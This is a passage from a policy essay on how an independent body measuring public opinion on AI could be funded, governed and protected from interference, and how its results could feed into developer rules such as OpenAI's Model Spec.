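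Countries that drop out also distort international trends. If trust in AI averages 50% across 20 countries and one where it is 80% leaves, the average falls to 48.4%. Trust seems to have fallen by 1.6 points, nearly five years of typical change, although nobody has changed their mind. Analysts can avoid this by including only countries that took part in every wave, but that group shrinks as the series grows.

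The European Values Study relies on separate sponsors in each country and has had to find them again for every wave. This makes it hard to interview everywhere at the same time. Fieldwork for the current wave began in 2025, and the study expects some countries to start as late as 2027. Such a delay matters little for views of religion or marriage, but it could matter a great deal for views of AI, because concern among Americans jumped within a year of ChatGPT's release. If one country had asked its questions just before the jump and its neighbour just after, the results would have shown a large difference between them that did not exist.

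The World Values Survey also leaves fundraising to national teams, which has let it reach many countries at little central cost. However, a country drops out if nobody there can raise the money, presumably most often where people are poor or the government dislikes independent polling. A global survey of views on AI funded this way would miss some of the people developers hear from least.

### Sponsors who want something new

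Research funders like to pay for innovation. The European Commission is giving the ESS €3.2 million over 30 months from June 2026. Centerdata, a Dutch research institute taking part, says the project will introduce AI tools and try to recruit more member countries. The project will also improve the software for web questionnaires and extend an online panel to Germany, the Netherlands and Serbia. These are sensible investments, and better software may make future waves cheaper. But the grant does not guarantee that the core questions will be asked again, and the money will stop in late 2028.

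The current GSS award shows the same pressure on applicants. Its stated aims are to expand the survey's content, invest in new methods and reach more users. Continuing to track social trends, the reason most researchers value the GSS, appears only in a subordinate clause of the first aim. NORC presumably emphasized what it expects a science agency to reward.

This preference is wrong for a series that measures change, because later waves add more than early ones. Extending a biennial series from 14 years to 28 makes it almost three times as sensitive to slow drift. Researchers also used the GSS mostly after its first decade. A programme officer who approves the first four-year grant will rarely still be in the job when the results become interesting.

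Paid modules bring in money from people who want answers to new questions. Topical modules take up about a third of a GSS interview, and the researchers who propose them have to find the funding. If sponsors paid for their full share of the interview time, they would together cover $2.5 million of a $7.5 million wave. Few would pay their full share, since they can run a few questions on a commercial online panel for far less. They are more likely to pay only what the extra minutes cost.

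Module income is also unreliable. Sponsors might pay for questions about AI agents in 2026 and lose interest by 2032, but the body would still have to sample addresses, send letters and check the answers. It would be safer to spend this income on things the body can do without, such as a larger sample of young people, and to fund the core from other sources. Staff would then have less reason to drop an old core question to make room for a sponsor's.

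### Levies and gifts from AI companies

AI companies could afford the whole survey. A levy that raised $3.75 million a year from companies with combined sales of $100 billion would take less than four cents from every $1,000 of sales. They would also benefit from reliable figures on what the public expects.

Britain recently made a similar change to how gambling companies fund research on gambling harm and the treatment of addicts. The companies used to make voluntary donations, but since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy, a fifth of which goes to research. Because the levy is compulsory, a company cannot withdraw its money when it dislikes a finding. But a legislature can repeal a levy or divert the proceeds, and a levy that only one country imposes will probably pay only for a survey of that country.

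Voluntary gifts are quicker to arrange. Anthropic already pays for its own large surveys, and it or a competitor could fund an outside body now. But yearly gifts are a poor basis for a long series of surveys, even if the donor never tries to influence the results. A typical attitude takes about 16 years to change enough to be detected between two waves, and neither OpenAI, founded in 2015, nor Anthropic, founded in 2021, has existed that long. A body meant to last fifty years has to assume that some of its first donors will merge, fail or change their business.

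A single irrevocable gift avoids that problem, because the donor can't take the money back and the body no longer depends on the donor's survival. Several companies could contribute so that the body isn't seen as one company's project. The body would still need rules against company influence, but they would be easier to enforce against a donor with no further payment to withhold.

### What an endowment would have to cover

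If a wave costs $7 million to $8 million and yields 4,000 interviews, each interview costs $1,750 to $2,000. That includes the archive, documentation and staff as well as the interviewer's time. The 2024 call specified 2,500 new respondents per wave, which at the same total would have cost $2,800 to $3,200 each. NORC is aiming for 4,000 because it will offer the web questionnaire first and rely less on interviewers.

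At $7.5 million every two years, the body would spend an average of $3.75 million a year. Let $C$ be that annual cost, $r$ the yearly return on the endowment and $g$ the yearly growth in survey costs. To pay for the survey indefinitely, the body needs an endowment of

$$E = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

If investments return 6.5% and survey costs grow by 2.5%, the body can spend 4% of the endowment each year. It then needs an endowment of about $94 million ($3.75 million divided by 0.04). This figure is sensitive to both rates. If survey costs grew by 3.5%, the body could spend only 3% a year and would need $125 million. Survey costs could easily outpace general inflation, because the work depends on skilled people and because falling response rates mean more letters and visits per completed questionnaire.

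The body also needs a reserve for changes of method, because every bridge wave requires a second sample. At the full average cost, a second sample of 4,000 would add $7.5 million, and bridging in two consecutive waves would add up to $15 million. These figures are probably overestimates, because the archive and most of the staff would not double.

If the method changes every 20 years, the reserve $R$ has to earn $15 million in that time and still be as large as before, after allowing for rising costs. With a return 4% above the growth in costs,

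$$R\,(1.04^{20}-1) = 15 \text{ million}$$

so $R$ is about $12.6 million. If the method changes every 10 years, the reserve has to be about $31 million. Survey methods have changed faster in the past decade than in the three before it, so founders with generous donors should aim for the larger figure.

| What the endowment pays for | Average cost per year | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 interviews every two years, 4% payout | $3.75 million | $94 million |
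| The same, plus two bridge waves every 20 years | $4.25 million | $106 million |
| The same as the first row, 3% payout | $3.75 million | $125 million |
| 3,000 interviews every two years, 4% payout | $2.8 million | $70 million |
| A small permanent staff and the archive, 4% payout | $1 million | $25 million |

The second row counts the yearly income that the reserve could otherwise provide. The fourth assumes that the cost falls in proportion to the number of interviews, but the body would save less because many of its costs are fixed. All figures are for one country at American prices.

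An endowment can also lose value. If the $94 million fell by 30%, a 4% payout would provide $5.25 million for the next wave, enough for about 2,800 interviews at the same cost per interview. With a design effect of 1.5, the smallest change the survey could reliably detect between two waves of that size would be 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 for two waves of 4,000. This loss of precision is modest compared with having no wave at all. The body could reduce it by basing each payout on the endowment's average value over several years.

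The harder objection to an endowment is that it ties up $94 million to fund a survey that spends only $3.75 million a year. Spent directly, the same money would pay for 25 years of work, and a donor might reasonably prefer that, or prefer to support ten other projects. An endowment also protects a bad survey, since nobody has to be convinced to renew its funding. A sponsor who reviews the work every four years can insist on improvements, so an endowed body would need some other form of outside review.

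### Starting with less

Founders who can't raise $94 million could begin by endowing only the staff and records needed to resume the series after a gap. Missing one wave does little harm to the measurement of a long trend. In a series of eight biennial waves of 2,000 people, removing a middle wave leaves the slowest detectable drift almost unchanged, at about 0.30 points a year. The main loss is that sudden changes become harder to date, because four years would pass between measurements instead of two. Losing the staff and their records would do far more damage, because a new team might change the question wording or the sampling without noticing.

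A permanent staff of five or six people might cost $1 million a year, which would require an endowment of about $25 million. They would look after the archive, maintain the questionnaire and prepare each wave. The body would raise money for fieldwork from governments, foundations and perhaps a levy, and could pay for innovations with project grants and modules, as the ESS and the GSS do. If no fieldwork money came in, the staff could run a very small survey or wait two years.

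A monitoring body should try to raise its endowment before the first survey wave. Sponsors are most generous when a project is new, and public interest in AI is unusually high now. If the body accepts a four-year grant and plans to ask for an endowment later, it will have only two waves of data, almost no detectable trends and nothing new to announce when it asks.

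## Governing the body and protecting its independence

An endowment would keep a monitoring body going if its sponsors lost interest, but it would not stop the people in charge from rewording an awkward question or withholding an unwelcome result. Who could do that depends on the body's legal form. The long-running surveys have quite different legal forms, and a statistical office set up by law has another.

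### Four legal forms

| Who can... | General Social Survey, a project inside NORC | European Social Survey, a consortium of states | European Values Study, a foundation | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a statutory office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change the questions? | The principal investigators and a board of scholars | The director and a scientific team | A council of national programme directors | The bureau, with approval from the White House budget office |
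| dismiss the head? | NORC, though NSF must approve a successor | The member states, by a two-thirds vote | Probably the foundation's board and the national partners, who fill the top posts | The president |
| delay publication? | NORC, within NSF's limit of 12 months | The director | The executive committee, or a national team that delivers late | In normal times, nobody outside the bureau |
| close it? | NSF, by ending its grants | The member states, by a three-quarters vote | Probably the foundation's board | Congress |

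The General Social Survey (GSS) is not a legal entity. NORC has a Board of Overseers approve the content of each survey. Sitting members nominate new ones, usually for four-year terms, but under the terms of NSF's latest grant competition, its programme officer has final approval of the membership. This matters little while the officer is a scientist who wants a good survey, but under an administration that disliked the results, it would let NSF choose the people who approve the questions.

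The European Social Survey (ESS) belongs to 28 member states, which meet as a General Assembly. Under its statutes (European Social Survey, 2024), each member normally has one vote, whatever it pays. Britain has one vote although, as host, it owed about €718,000, or 24%, of the €2.95 million in central contributions for 2024–25. Germany paid sixteen times as much as Estonia for the same vote. The Assembly appoints the director for four years, and removing a director early requires six weeks' notice and the support of two thirds of the members voting. A country that wants to leave must give 24 months' notice, so one government can't wreck the next wave's central budget by leaving suddenly.

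Scientists have limited formal power in the ESS. Eight social scientists sit on a scientific advisory board and six specialists on a methods board, but the Assembly and the director may ignore their advice. The main exception is the scientific board's power to choose the teams that design the rotating modules. An ethics board, which the Assembly added in April 2024, can also overrule the director on research with human subjects, according to the European Social Survey's *ESS ERIC Standing Orders* (2024). The Assembly has full power over operations, so a majority of governments could in principle remove a question about immigration. This is unlikely, mainly because 28 governments seldom want the same thing. *ESS announces change to data collection methodology* reports that the Assembly approved the switch to self-completion on its scientific team's recommendation.

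The European Values Study is a charitable foundation under Dutch law. Its Council of Program Directors, with one member per country, approves the final questionnaire and the method (European Values Study, *Organization*). A smaller assembly of full partners sets the compulsory standards, fees and budget, and can end a partnership (European Values Study, *Council of Program Directors*). The foundation's unpaid board controls contracts and has the highest legal authority.

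The people who run the survey and the people who hold the legal power overlap, although this arrangement formally separates them. The European Values Study's *General information* (2022) names four board members, and by early 2024 three of them also sat on the executive committee that runs the survey, two as its chair and secretary. The ESS statutes normally allow only the director and deputies to sit on more than one body. Overlap saves time in a small organisation that relies on volunteers, but a board can hardly check a committee made up largely of its own members.

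A statutory office has the strongest claim to permanence, but its head can still have little protection from dismissal. American law gives the commissioner of labour statistics a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and the president holds the power of removal.

### How the rules for official statistics work

Governments have reasons to want more favorable numbers than their statisticians produce. In 1994 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have published *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* since 1992. Both documents set out good practice, but no court enforces them. They rely on working practices that make interference difficult or at least visible, and a body that measures views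 of AI could write nearly all of these practices into its charter.

The simplest habit is to announce release dates long in advance. Suppose public trust in AI is flat, and a funder can quietly bury every wave that happens to come out below the true figure. If each wave has a standard error of $\sigma$, the published waves will be too high by an average of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

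With 2,000 people, a design effect of 1.5 and an evenly split question, $\sigma$ is 1.4 points, so the published figures would overstate trust by 1.1 points, more than three years of typical change, without anyone falsifying anything. If the publication date is fixed, everyone notices when a report is late, though suppression is still possible. The first ESS Round 12 data are delayed, very probably for a technical reason, but outsiders would not have to guess if the ESS had to name a release day and explain any delay.

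Limits on early access restrict who can see results between the end of the analysis and their release. In the United States, the president's economic advisers see the monthly jobs figures the day before release, and officials may not comment until after publication. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the release, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to the numbers, and investors correctly guessed that they were good. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017. ESS rules bar privileged access for anyone except the people processing the data.

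An AI company that learns the results a week early could trade on them or, less obviously, ask the staff to recheck the one result it dislikes. If the staff recheck only unwelcome results, they will find only the errors that made the company look bad, and the corrected report will be biased toward the company even if every correction is right.

Published methods make tampering harder. A director under orders to lower a figure would have to change a documented step, which outsiders would see, or falsify the data, which many colleagues would know about. The UN principles also entitle statisticians to comment when others misuse their figures. A monitoring body should claim that right explicitly, because a developer that claims "most people want this" based on a question that sharply divided respondents will reach far more readers than the original report.

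Professional appointment means that the head gets the job for skill in statistics and the staff choose methods on technical grounds. It protects independence mostly before any conflict starts, because a head whose reputation depends on other statisticians has more to lose by distorting a result than by annoying a sponsor.

Open data lets outsiders repeat the analysis, within the limits of confidentiality. The National Science Foundation's *The General Social Survey (GSS)* (2007), the report of an outside review, recommended releasing all core and module data to all users at the same time. An AI monitoring body could do the same, but it shouldn't copy the European Social Survey's rule against commercial use, which generally allows exceptions for cases of academic relevance. That rule would seem to bar developers from using the data to tune a product's defaults, and developers are the people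 the body most needs to reach.

### Dismissals at the top

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, alleging without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024, and a federal regulation that took effect that December required government departments to respect the professional independence of their statistical agencies, but neither prevented her dismissal.

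As far as outsiders can tell, dismissing the commissioner did not change the figures. Career staff compile the jobs report by published procedures, and the commissioner sees the estimates only when they are finished. The next report came out on schedule, on 5 September. It showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss, both unwelcome results for the White House.

Public confidence is harder to protect. *Voices from the Data Community* (2026), a report by the American polling company SSRS, found that 53% of Americans trusted federal statistics in June 2025 and 47% in March 2026. The dismissal happened between those dates, but so did a long government shutdown and many other events, so the drop can't be attributed to the dismissal alone. In the March survey, 72% still thought that federal data collection should continue regardless of political decisions.

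The shutdown also showed that agencies can't meet fixed release dates when staff are not working. Staff did not collect the household survey for October 2025, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap in a monthly series that began in 1948. SSRS also describes two kinds of damage that a rule protecting the director from dismissal would not prevent. In early 2025 agencies took datasets offline to remove variables such as sexual orientation and gender identity, and many statistical agencies lost 30% to 40% of their staff during the year.

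On 24 April 2026 the White House fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets policy for NSF (NISO, *April Brings Funding Cut Proposals, Board Firings to the National Science Foundation*, 2026). Their six-year terms were staggered to stop any one president from replacing them all quickly, but this did not protect them from being fired all at once. According to Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), the seats were still empty in September.

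Widder traces the dismissal to 2012, when Congress stopped requiring the Senate to confirm board members, which he says "opened a door". The labour statistics case makes this doubtful, since the Senate had confirmed McEntarfer and she was dismissed anyway. Confirmation seems to help more after a dismissal, by making it harder for a president to install a bad replacement. The White House withdrew its first choice to replace McEntarfer, E. J. Antoni, after economists on both the left and right objected and support in the Senate looked uncertain.

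### Bodies that lost their funding

The US Office of Technology Assessment studied the likely effects of new technologies for Congress from the early 1970s, which makes it the nearest American precedent for a public body that monitors a technology on the legislature's behalf. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office and appointed its director for six years. This balance worked against capture by either party, but it did not stop a new Republican majority from ending the office's funding of about $22 million a year in 1995, as part of a general effort to cut spending. Congress never repealed the act that created the office, so it still exists in law but has no staff or money.

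Critics complained that the office's reports took too long to be useful in a legislative fight. A body that needs fifteen years to detect a typical change in values should expect the same complaint, and few people will rush to defend it. The office's reports survived because universities and government archives kept copies. The ESS statutes require the director to try to place the data with a safe third party if the consortium closes. A new body should deposit its data with a third party in a second country from its first wave, because a director who is closing an organisation may have little time or money left for archiving.

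The Danish Board of Technology was also backed by law. It was known abroad for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts about a technology and writes a report. In late 2011 the Danish government moved to end its public funding, and parliament repealed the law. Its staff and supporters set up an independent foundation in 2012 and continued under the old name, funded largely by European research projects and commissioned work.

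The Danish board survived because it could find other customers. The American office's only client was also its only funder and its governing body, so a single decision closed it. But relying on commissions, as the Danish board did, makes it harder to measure change, because an organisation that lives on commissions studies what its clients want studied that year. It would struggle to ask the same sixty questions every two years if no particular client had requested them.

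These cases suggest that formal rules protect statistics fairly well, protect people poorly, and barely protect an organisation at all when one authority both appoints its leaders and funds it. The rules may deserve more credit than this, since all four cases were failures and interference that rules deterred leaves no record, but the weak point was the same in each case.

The body would be more independent as a foundation with its own endowment and several appointing bodies. Suppose national academies, a group of member governments and an association of survey researchers each appoint three of its nine board members, and cannot recall them before their terms end. If dismissing the director takes six votes, no appointer's three members can do it alone. A separate scientific committee would decide questions and methods, and the board could delay its decisions for one survey wave but not overturn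 them. The founders should register the foundation in a country with independent courts and name a fallback country. The European Social Survey's statutes name Norway as the fallback, in case Britain's relations with the European Union changed.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies can't dismiss anyone, but they can offer funding. Choosing the survey question would help them far more than controlling which results are released. The share of Americans who answered positively was 25 percentage points higher for Quinnipiac's question about AI than for Pew's. Even if timing and survey method explain some of that gap, a company that chose the wording could gain perhaps ten times as much as it would by withholding unfavorable survey waves.

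NORC's *Guidelines for Paid Supplements to the GSS 2026* already let an outside funder propose anything from a single question to a module of about 15 minutes. The board and the principal investigators judge each proposal, which must be of high scientific quality, be useful to many people besides the funder, and not disturb the answers to later questions in the interview. The investigators may rework the items with the funder or refer them to a committee of outside specialists. The funder pays for the fieldwork but has no right to insist on a wording.

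An AI body could adopt these rules almost unchanged, with two additions. One is to print an AI company's name beside the result of any question it paid for. NORC typically thanks sponsors collectively, so readers can't easily match a question to the organisation that paid for it. That is harmless when the sponsors are universities, but readers should be told if an AI company paid for a question about how much people enjoy talking to chatbots.

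The other gap is that scientific review can reject a slanted question but can't add one that no sponsor has offered to fund. No developer is likely to pay to learn whether the public wants developers to be liable for the harm their models do. The scientific committee therefore needs its own budget for modules. NORC has one for the 2026 wave, paid for by the main NSF grant. Researchers compete on scientific merit to add questions and don't need outside money.

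Pooling contributions to the general budget prevents any payment from being tied to a particular result. A ceiling on each funder's share limits the damage if one leaves. At $3.75 million a year and a ceiling of 20%, the body needs at least five funders, none paying more than $750,000.

| Share lost when one funder leaves | Interviews left per wave | Smallest reliably detectable change between two such waves |
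|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 3.8 points |
| 20% | 3,200 | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 2,000 | 5.4 points |

The table assumes that interviews fall in proportion to income, which is optimistic because some costs are fixed. A director could risk offending a funder if losing its money meant losing only half a point of precision, but would probably hesitate if it meant losing half the sample.

A ceiling per company isn't enough, because AI companies have some interests in common. If five developers each supplied 20% of the body's income, all of its funders would prefer findings that the public is relaxed about AI. A second ceiling should therefore limit the whole industry's share, perhaps to a third of income. A developer and its large investors should count as one funder, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and both Google and Amazon have stakes in Anthropic. Gifts in kind should also count toward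 the ceilings, at list price. A body that uses free access to one company's model to code thousands of answers depends on that company, even if its accounts show no payment from it.

These ceilings could also leave the body short of money. If only one company offers funding at the start, a strict limit means turning it away and perhaps having no survey. The limit should be strict for yearly payments, because the donor can always threaten to stop them, and looser for an irrevocable gift to the endowment. The body could still hold most of a very large gift in reserve until other donors had matched it.

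Contributing money should not give a funder a vote. Switzerland, for example, contributed €99,194 to the ESS in 2024–25 as an observer. It may attend and speak at the Assembly but cannot vote, and the chair can ask it to leave. AI companies could have the same status. Their staff know which decisions are coming and which questions already make no sense to users, and the scientific committee should hear this before it finalizes the question wording.

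Conflicts of interest will be common, since many people who understand AI have worked for a developer, hold its shares or take its grants. Excluding all of them would leave a committee that knows little about the subject. It would be better to publish every member's interests each year, keep anyone with a current financial tie from voting, and make senior staff wait two years before joining a company that funds the body. Declarations alone don't remove bias, but they let readers check whether the members who argued for a question had a reason to want a particular answer.

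### Whom the public would trust

A body can follow all these rules and still fail if the public doesn't believe it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by RAND, an American research organisation, in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible entity oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% rated it 6 or more out of 10, including 48% who rated it 10.

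People agreed much less about who should do it. The survey asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, and offered the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of those who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships, even though most of the sample also thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

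Sargent and colleagues interpreted "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents surely meant that, but the answer fits equally well with trusting nobody on the list. The list also omitted non-profits, although the earlier question had given "a non-profit organization" as an example of an overseer. A foundation that measures public values would be closest to that missing option.

Respondents who rated monitoring one point more important had about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Those with household incomes of $100,000 or more had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership as those with incomes under $25,000. If "none of the above" often means distrust, poorer Americans are the hardest to win over, and a body that describes the whole public needs to include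 them.

Running AI systems is a much bigger job than asking people about them, so these answers apply only loosely to the body. They do favour sharing control rather than giving it to one government or one industry. The body could get better evidence by asking the question about itself in its first wave, with a non-profit organisation among the options and separate answers for "I trust none of these" and "not sure".

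### Who checks the body

Every safeguard described so far makes the body harder to influence, and so harder to correct. If a foundation has an endowment, a director who is nearly impossible to dismiss, funders with no vote and scientists who choose the questions, it could become complacent or drift towards the politics of the academics who run it. Voters can remove a government that meddles with statistics, but they have no way to remove these academics.

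Open data solves part of this problem, because critics can reanalyse the results, but they can't reanalyse answers to questions that the body never asked. Outside reviews at fixed intervals address it more fully. The GSS has been reviewed this way to some extent. In 1997 the National Science Board resolved that NSF should normally hold a new competition whenever a grant expired, so NORC has had to defend its record every few years. Before the competition for the 2010 wave, NSF brought 21 experts together for two days in May 2007. They praised the survey's basic design, but called its ways of distributing data "confusing and badly outdated" and wanted its board to have more say over content. Another group of scholars reviewed the survey in 2016, and NSF included several of their suggestions in its 2024 call.

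Those reviews led to changes, but they were not fully independent. James Davis, who had founded the survey, and Tom Smith, who was then running it, both took part in 2007, and most of the others knew it well. Scholars whose research depends on a survey will rarely recommend closing it. Both reviews also missed the word NORC had dropped from its question on same-sex marriage.

A monitoring body could improve on this by splitting the job between a paid auditor and a larger panel. After every wave, the auditor would compare the questionnaire used with the previous one, check that the results came out on the promised day, and confirm each funder's share of the income. Every eight years, or four biennial waves, the panel would ask whether the body still measures the right things. The academies or another outside institution should choose the panel, and at least half its members should never have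 worked with the data. A few could be members of the public drawn at random from past respondents. The panel would publish its report without needing the board's approval, and the board would have to answer each recommendation in writing within six months.

The ESS statutes allow the Assembly to commission independent reviews but do not require it to. A charter should require reviews on fixed dates, because a board will probably want a review least when it needs one.

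The consequences of a bad review matter as much as its timing. In the American system, a survey that does badly in the competition can lose its grant, and the public loses a wave of data. Replacing a failing director should be easier than making up for a missing wave, which nobody can collect afterwards. The charter could therefore let a simple majority of the board dismiss the director within a year of a critical review, while keeping the two-thirds rule at all other times. The reviewers would have no power over individual questions or release dates, because otherwise anyone who wanted to change a question would only need to get onto the panel.

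## Carrying results into developers' and regulators' decisions

A well-governed monitoring body can still have no effect on AI models if the people who write the rules for those models never have to respond to its results. In August 2025 OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to a public consultation, which few developers have done. Its account shows where public views changed the text and where they did not.

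### From rankings to a revised Model Spec

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits those studies with some of the changes made that February. For the larger exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might want different answers. Every prompt came with four possible replies, three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of opinions on how to respond and one from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the replies, explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good reply and wrote their own.

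Participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies as the Spec would. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, a random ranking would score 50%, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model's rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than the Spec's text.

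Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept the drafts that made the ranking model agree more closely with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response to a consultation with 100,000 participants.

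Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that a person looking at one prompt could not see, such as mass manipulation. They adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", which left it unclear whether a model could argue for a named candidate. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician, party or campaign. This wording was in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) by 27 October, two months after the company announced the results. A model may now write a speech for Candidate X, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities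 to turn him against the mayor.

OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. According to OwnYourAI, many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change until it had done more research and product work.

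Both of these proposals concerned rules that users cannot override. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority. This is reasonable because the highest rules exist to prevent harm to third parties, whose interests a user's preferences may not reflect. But it also means that the public has the most influence over defaults, which people can already change, and the least over rules they cannot override.

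OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the exercise. Only people who could read English could take part. OpenAI's staff chose the prompts, so participants could not raise subjects the company had not thought of. Participants judged each behaviour separately, so they could assess erotica, for example, without having to consider child safety. Nobody asked them afterwards whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

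### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI seems not to have repeated the full cycle. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a further analysis of the same participants' answers, *CoVal*, in January 2026. They cleaned up about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts and distilled them into no more than four compatible criteria per prompt. To test these, they asked 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and that reply also placed higher in the whole group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria are therefore a fair guide to the group's average preferences but a weak one to any individual's. The work produced a useful public dataset but no reported changes to the Model Spec.

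When OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, it said its models had become more capable and now take more consequential actions. Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in difficult cases. Survey results could help OpenAI find harder examples, because a case that splits the public evenly is very unlikely to have an obvious answer.

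Other developers also collected opinions in 2026 without publishing a procedure for acting on them. For example, a reader can't trace any result of Anthropic's large surveys to a particular sentence of its constitution. Developers have no established practice to copy. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, November 2026) noted that little independent guidance existed on how to write behaviour documents at all.

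### Why a percentage does not settle a rule

Suppose OpenAI will allow erotica only if adults are entitled to it and age checks can keep children away from it. In a survey, the public answers a separate question about each condition, and the answers divide as follows.

| Share of the public | Are adults entitled to it? | Do age checks work well enough? | Should models write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
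| 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | Yes | No | No |
| 30% | No | Yes | No |
| Total answering yes | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Each condition has 70% support, so a developer that combined the two results would allow erotica, even though 60% of the public opposes it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Asking only whether to allow erotica would avoid the contradiction, but the developer would not learn that half of the opponents might change their minds if age checks improved. Whether age checks work is a question of fact, so a developer should not treat 70% agreement that they do as evidence.

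Percentages also leave out how much people care. In 2023 OpenAI gave grants to outside teams for experiments in public decision-making about AI. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that one team always found a small group who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never be barred from answering certain questions, and that majority votes kept producing rules this group strongly opposed. Strong feeling doesn't make a minority right, but a developer might reasonably give way to one if the majority hardly minds either way.

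It is also hard to derive general rules from people's judgments about particular cases. Hitzig and colleagues include a prompt asking about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the reply to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Someone could hold either view about this prompt and the opposite view about a prompt on, say, Mormon history. An institution could add up the answers to both prompts correctly and still not know what general rule people would accept.

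Finally, a behaviour that is harmless in one conversation may be harmful in a million. Asking for a letter tailored to one undecided friend is ordinary persuasion. A campaign that sends such letters to every voter in a country is doing something quite different, but participants who see a single prompt have no reason to think of that use.

Someone therefore has to weigh the evidence, the trade-offs and the minority's objections before a survey result can become a rule. The developer's own staff do this now, and they know the technology well but have an interest in the outcome. Members of the public could do some of this work if they had the time and the information.

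### The permanent citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium

The parliament of the German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of nearly 80,000 people, voted unanimously in February 2019 to set up a permanent body of this kind. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects and follows up on the results, but doesn't write recommendations. For each subject, it convenes a separate Citizens' Assembly of 25 to 50 residents drawn by lot, who hear from experts and interested groups over several weekends and then write their recommendations. The Council fills its vacancies by lot from people who have sat in an assembly, so its members know what the work involves.

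Parliament must respond to the recommendations but does not have to follow them. Assembly members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister then state whether and how they will act on each one, and must give reasons for any refusal. Within about a year, politicians and citizens meet again in public to check what has happened.

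The first assembly dealt with the care of sick and elderly people, and later ones with subjects such as inclusive schooling and affordable housing. The rules make it fairly easy to find out what politicians promised. Working out how much the assemblies changed is harder, because a minister can accept a proposal that the ministry already planned to carry out. A high acceptance rate would therefore be weak evidence of influence, unless someone had recorded the government's plans beforehand.

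Two features of the Belgian arrangement would suit AI well. Citizens choose the subjects, whereas OpenAI's participants could only respond to prompts its staff had selected. The follow-up meeting also makes it awkward for politicians to accept a proposal and then fail to act on it.

The duty to answer is harder to transfer to a developer. In Belgium it rests on a law, and voters can remove politicians who answer badly. A developer would have to bind itself by a public commitment or a contract with the monitoring body, and it could withdraw when an answer became embarrassing. An assembly of 50 people can plausibly represent a region the size of a large town, but not everyone who uses ChatGPT, because those users live in many countries. Starting with one assembly in one country and letting others set up their own would be more sensible.

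### Opinions before and after deliberation

A deliberative poll measures how people's views change when they learn about a subject. In *Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, qfrerichs (2019) proposed one about advanced AI and described the method. Pollsters first give a questionnaire to a random sample. Part of the sample then reads briefing materials, discusses the subject in small groups and questions experts. These participants answer the questionnaire again, and the pollsters publish both sets of answers. The post made a good case for trying this on AI. In an earlier American poll, 38% to 40% of respondents had no opinion on developing AI or neither supported nor opposed it, even after reading some information.

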